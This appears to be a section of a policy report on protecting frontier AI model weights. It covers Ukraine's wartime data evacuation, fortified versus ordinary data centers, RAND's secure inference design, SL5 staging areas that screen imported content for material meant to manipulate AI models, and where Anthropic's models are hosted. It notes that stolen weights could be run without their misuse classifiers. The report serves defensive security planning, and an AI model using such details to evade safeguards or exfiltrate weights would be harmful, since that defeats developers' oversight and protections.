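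### Copying Ukraine's government data abroad

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law kept government data out of the public cloud, so public bodies ran their systems on servers inside the country, according to a Microsoft report quoted in OODA Loop's *Microsoft Reports on Russian Cyber War and Disinformation Efforts in Ukraine*. Parliament changed the law on February 17, a week before Russia invaded, according to The Deep Dive's *From Missiles To Malware*.

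On the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials at Ukraine's embassy in London. Amazon's Liam Maxwell told The Stack that the company had storage devices in Ukraine within 48 hours. The first three were sent from Dublin, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). The Irish Times (2022) reports that they were about the size of a suitcase and crossed the border from Poland. Officials copied data from government servers onto the devices and then transferred it to Amazon's data centers abroad.

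By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had moved more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data, including data from 42 Ukrainian government authorities and 24 universities, according to its *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future*. Microsoft was also moving data, and its president, Brad Smith, said 16 of Ukraine's 17 ministries moved to the cloud within days, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'*.

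The move seems to have worked. C4ISRNET's *How the cloud saved Ukraine’s data from Russian attacks* reports that Microsoft judged Russia's physical attacks and hacking to have had limited effect, partly because the data and services had already dispersed into the cloud. Microsoft and Amazon both sell cloud services, so they have an interest in promoting this account, but the data losses at AWS and Yandex in 2026 support the same conclusion.

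### How well the comparison with government data holds

Model weights are even easier to copy than Ukraine's records. A link that could send a 2-terabyte model in under half an hour would take about three months to send 10 petabytes. A copy of finished weights also needs no updating, unlike a copy of government records, which change every day.

Computing for frontier AI is much harder to replace because it depends on hundreds of thousands of scarce AI chips, while Ukraine's tax and land databases could run on ordinary servers that Amazon and Microsoft already had abroad.

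Copying data abroad also did little to protect services that depended on local equipment, such as the household internet connections that failed when Russia bombed Ukrainian data centers in September 2026.

Ukraine gave foreign companies custody of its records because losing them looked more dangerous than a possible leak. An AI developer would find that harder to accept, because a leak could be the greater danger for a frontier model. Encrypting the backup and holding the key elsewhere would avoid most of the risk of a leak.

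Ukraine's parliament changed the law a week before the invasion, but an AI developer might not have that much time. If export rules, contracts or its own security policy would prevent it from moving weights in an emergency, it needs to decide in advance who can authorize the move, where the copy may go and who will hold the key.

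## Assigning work to fortified and ordinary sites

A developer could keep some of its work in fortified sites and the rest in ordinary data centers. Training a new model, running it for the company's own researchers and selling access to an older one put different things at risk and need different amounts of contact with the outside world.

| Work | Loss from theft | Loss from an outage | Delay and isolation it tolerates | Layout that fits |
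|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | A model that no rival has yet | Idle chips and a later release | Can run in isolation, but its chips need fast links to one another | One fortified campus, with encrypted checkpoints at a second |
| Using unreleased models for AI research | The best model and the research it produces | Possibly a lead that the developer never regains | Can wait minutes or hours, and can run in isolation | Two or three fortified sites |
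| Serving current models to the public | Close to that for an unreleased model | Revenue, and customers' own operations | Can often wait seconds, but needs outside connections | Several well-guarded sites in a few countries |
| Serving older models | Less commercially, but misuse is still possible | Small if other sites can take over | As above | Many ordinary sites |
| Government use | The model, and secrets in the questions | Possibly lives | Varies from secret analysis to battlefield use | Fortified sites in several regions, with weaker models near the front |

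These entries are judgments, and the one on older models is the most debatable.

### Why automated research can run in isolation

The draft SL5 Standard is written mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. At that stage, a model's main users would be other programs and staff inside the company. The model would propose an experiment, computers elsewhere on the isolated network would run it, and the results would go back to the model, with no need for a customer or an internet connection at any step.

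The researchers would still need new papers, software and data from outside. Under the draft, all of this first goes to a staging area physically separate from internal systems, where software checks it for content designed to manipulate AI models. People then review the flagged items, or a sample of them.

Suppose the software flags one item in a thousand and each review takes five minutes. A laboratory that imports 10,000 documents a day would have ten to review, which would take less than an hour. A public service with 100 million requests a day would have 100,000 to review, which would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and its customers would have to wait for the reviews.

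The draft also treats a model's answers as something to protect, because rivals can use them to train a similar model. A laboratory can keep most of those answers in-house, but a public service sells them to customers.

### What the public needs

Avoiding delay is the usual reason to run models near their users, but it is a weak reason for the strongest models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took 108 seconds to produce its first token. Sending a request across an ocean and returning the answer adds about 0.2 seconds. Distance matters more for small, fast models.

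Customers' rules about where their data may go are a stronger reason. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft had no European zone for Claude models, and quotes a practitioner who said a large Dutch bank refused to use them through Microsoft because of this. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes between where conversations are stored and where the model processes them. A developer can store conversations in Europe without sending any weights there, but if the customer also wants the processing done in Europe, the chips there have to read the weights.

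An outage in June showed how customers can cope without the newest models. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

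Extra sites wouldn't have helped, because the order applied to all of them. But Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. If a strike or a fire stopped the few sites running the newest model, older models at many sites could provide the same kind of backup for customers who could manage with weaker answers.

### Government use

Governments have reasons to want both secrecy and many sites. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that federal agencies are rapidly adopting AI systems that act without human oversight or provide the main basis for decisions. It warns that interruptions at the data centers running these systems could endanger vital national functions. According to Defense.info, the Pentagon's next cloud contract is meant to extend AI beyond a handful of fixed facilities to places where an enemy disrupts communications.

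An enemy could capture a small data center near the front, so the military should put only models there whose loss it could accept. Intelligence analysts at home could use a stronger model housed in a fortified building, since they often work on isolated networks already and their questions may be as secret as the model's weights.

### RAND's secure inference data centers

RAND published a design for such buildings in August 2026. Its secure inference data centers would run finished models and meet SL5. The design strictly partitions the system, so an attacker who takes over one part doesn't automatically control the others. Each center needs a path for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers. Each path has its own one-way data diode, so an attacker can't use the incoming path to take data out.

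RAND also wants engineers to prove mathematically that the rules for exchanging messages between the parts have the required security properties. A proof covers every sequence of messages that its assumptions allow, including rare ones that tests can miss. It doesn't cover anything outside those assumptions, such as a bribed guard.

A March 2026 presentation seems to describe an earlier stage of the same work. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, listed the steps a data center has to carry out, removed every step and feature they could, and then set security rules for the rest. They made five main choices:

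- service that can be slow and intermittent
- fixed software and no networking
- custom equipment built for one purpose
- restricted deliveries
- as few people on site as possible

They found that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". Their last choice would help with insiders, since each post that two people staff around the clock needs eight to ten employees.

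RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. Public services are a poor fit because their customers expect frequent updates and models that can reach other systems. For example, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists web search and code execution as features.

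Emergency response is a surprising item on RAND's list if the centers still provide only intermittent service. RAND may have improved their availability since March, or may mean emergency planning that can wait. An agency could also build several centers. If each of three is available 90% of the time and their interruptions are independent, at least one is available 99.9% of the time.

The design is fairly easy to repeat at several sites because finished weights don't need to be synchronized and engineers would do most of the design work and proofs only once. If each center had a 0.2% annual risk of theft, a tenth of the 2% used earlier for an ordinary site, ten centers together would have about the same risk as one ordinary site.

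This calculation again assumes that thefts are independent, but ten identical centers would share any design flaw that a proof missed. A new model could also need different software, and engineers would then have to update and check the supposedly fixed software at every center. The design therefore suits customers who are content to keep one model for a long time.

A fortified center also does little to keep a model secret if ordinary sites hold the same weights. With five ordinary sites, thieves have a 9.6% chance per year of stealing the weights, however secure the center is. Some government users might still want a fortified center because it would protect their questions and make it harder for anyone to alter the model secretly. But to keep the weights secret, the developer has to assign each model to only one kind of site.

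### Which work can go abroad

Brookings published the first paper in a series on overseas AI data centers in August 2026. The paper sets out questions that the rest of the series is due to address over the following nine months. Brookings plans to compare the risks of different kinds of computing in different countries, taking into account:

- the host country's laws, security and political alignment with the United States
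- who owns and runs the site
- which weaknesses technology, contracts or diplomacy could reduce

Brookings considers inference for research, as well as training, especially risky to place abroad. A rule that kept training at home but let all inference go overseas would therefore be too simple, because a developer could train its best unreleased model at home and then send it abroad.

Brookings also worries that host governments could gain influence over American decisions, because data centers are expensive to move. It compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips and suggests that the United States might end up promising to defend the sites. This risk is greatest for large training clusters, which take years to replace. A developer that serves only older models from a country can leave more easily if it has spare chips elsewhere, although it may lose local customers.

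The amount of computing that companies have a commercial reason to place abroad may grow. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, but it also cites a report in which the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear.

One plausible set of conditions would keep training and research inference in the developer's home country. Current models could run in close allies, at sites run by the developer or a trusted cloud company, on chips that hide the weights from local staff. Older models could run in more places. The developer would still have to consider whether each host government might seize a model and misuse it, since a government that sends soldiers to a site can overcome most of the other protections. Google.org, Google's charity, funds the Brookings project, so readers may want to check whether the eventual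 framework favors companies that already build abroad.

### Where Anthropic's models run now

Lists published by Anthropic and its cloud partners roughly show where Anthropic's models run. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) reports that customers could buy access to Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google the day after its release in November 2026. But a company that sells access doesn't necessarily hold the model's weights.

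Microsoft's customers, for example, can use 18 Claude models, but Anthropic lists only seven that can run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The six Fable and Mythos models run only on what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure. Anthropic may be keeping its strongest models off Azure partly for security, but that can't be the whole explanation, because five older models aren't on Azure either. Anthropic also rents much of its computing, so "Anthropic infrastructure" may be in a building that another company owns.

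AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows that customers can send requests to the model from 33 commercial cloud regions, including the damaged ones in the UAE and Bahrain. Many of these regions probably just forward the requests. AWS names the regions where requests may be processed only for customers in the United States and Canada, and it lists six. One of its two regions for US government work can also process requests without sending them elsewhere, so it must hold a copy of the model. AWS doesn't list where requests go if a customer accepts processing anywhere in the world.

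A smaller model from October 2025 has a longer list. AWS's page *Claude Haiku 4.5* lists 20 commercial regions, from Oregon to Mumbai, that may process regional requests. This difference is what one would expect if Anthropic kept its strongest models at fewer sites, but Haiku 4.5 has also had nearly a year longer to be added to more regions.

Strong models can also spread quickly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a developer's test, found that Fable 5 was listed in two AWS regions on June 10 and in five on July 1, including Ireland and Tokyo. However, the lists may show where customers could reach the model rather than where its weights were.

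None of these documents gives a rule on which countries or buildings may hold the weights. AWS (2026) says that Anthropic has made Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", which brings extra policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever the model is offered. The SL5 draft uses the same term for models that need SL5 protection. Anthropic's label doesn't appear to limit where the weights can go. The government's June order was also about who could use the models.

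### The trouble with tiers

Keeping the best model in fortified sites protects it only if the ordinary sites hold something less valuable. Today's public models may not be less valuable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which only approved organizations can use, are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. AWS describes safeguards of this kind on Fable 5.1 as classifiers that block requests. A thief could run the stolen weights without the classifiers, so stealing Fable would probably be about as useful as stealing Mythos.

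A developer could respond by fortifying every site that runs its newest model and moving that model to ordinary sites when a better one replaces it, but the old model would be as capable as before. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June, and by November customers could run Opus 4.8 and two newer Opus models on Azure. If AI keeps improving quickly, ordinary sites will run stronger models next year than fortified sites run today.

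The SL5 draft avoids this problem by letting developers set capability thresholds, so that whether a model needs protection depends on what it can do, not how new it is. But if a threshold stays fixed, more models pass it each year until a developer has to fortify nearly everything it sells. A developer could raise the threshold as the world's defenses improve. That might work for hacking, because software companies can fix the flaws an older model can find. It is harder to justify for help with biological weapons, where defenses such as vaccines may take much longer.

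Running a model at many ordinary sites also earns revenue that the developer would give up by keeping it at a few fortified ones. For illustration, suppose the theft of a new model would cost its developer $10 billion, and that this loss halves every six months as rivals catch up. If the annual risk of theft is 0.2% at each fortified site and 2% at each ordinary site, the combined risk is 0.4% for two fortified sites and 33% for twenty ordinary ones. Moving the model to the ordinary sites would add an expected loss of about $3.3 billion a year at release, but only about $820 million a year if the developer waited twelve months. If broad service earned an extra $1 billion a year, the developer should wait about ten months.

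However, customers pay most for new models. If the extra profit also halved every six months, both sides of the comparison would shrink at the same rate, so waiting would never help. The developer should then spread the model immediately or not at all, depending on which side was larger at the start. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people if a thief misuses the model. A company that doesn't pay for that harm will tend to release its weights to ordinary sites too early.

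Someone also has to enforce the division of work between fortified and ordinary sites. Amazon listed 16 Claude models on its cloud service in October 2026. If each ran in 20 regions, the company would have 320 placements to track, and every region might contain several copies. A site that is acceptable when a model is released may also become unsafe while the model is still there. AWS won't retire Fable 5.1, for example, before September 2027, a year after its launch.

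Confidential computing could enforce part of the policy, because the key server could withhold the key from chips outside approved sites. That would stop an engineer from running the model elsewhere by mistake. But managers who wanted to reach a new market could add another site to the list. If an outside body held one share of the key, the company couldn't approve a new site alone.
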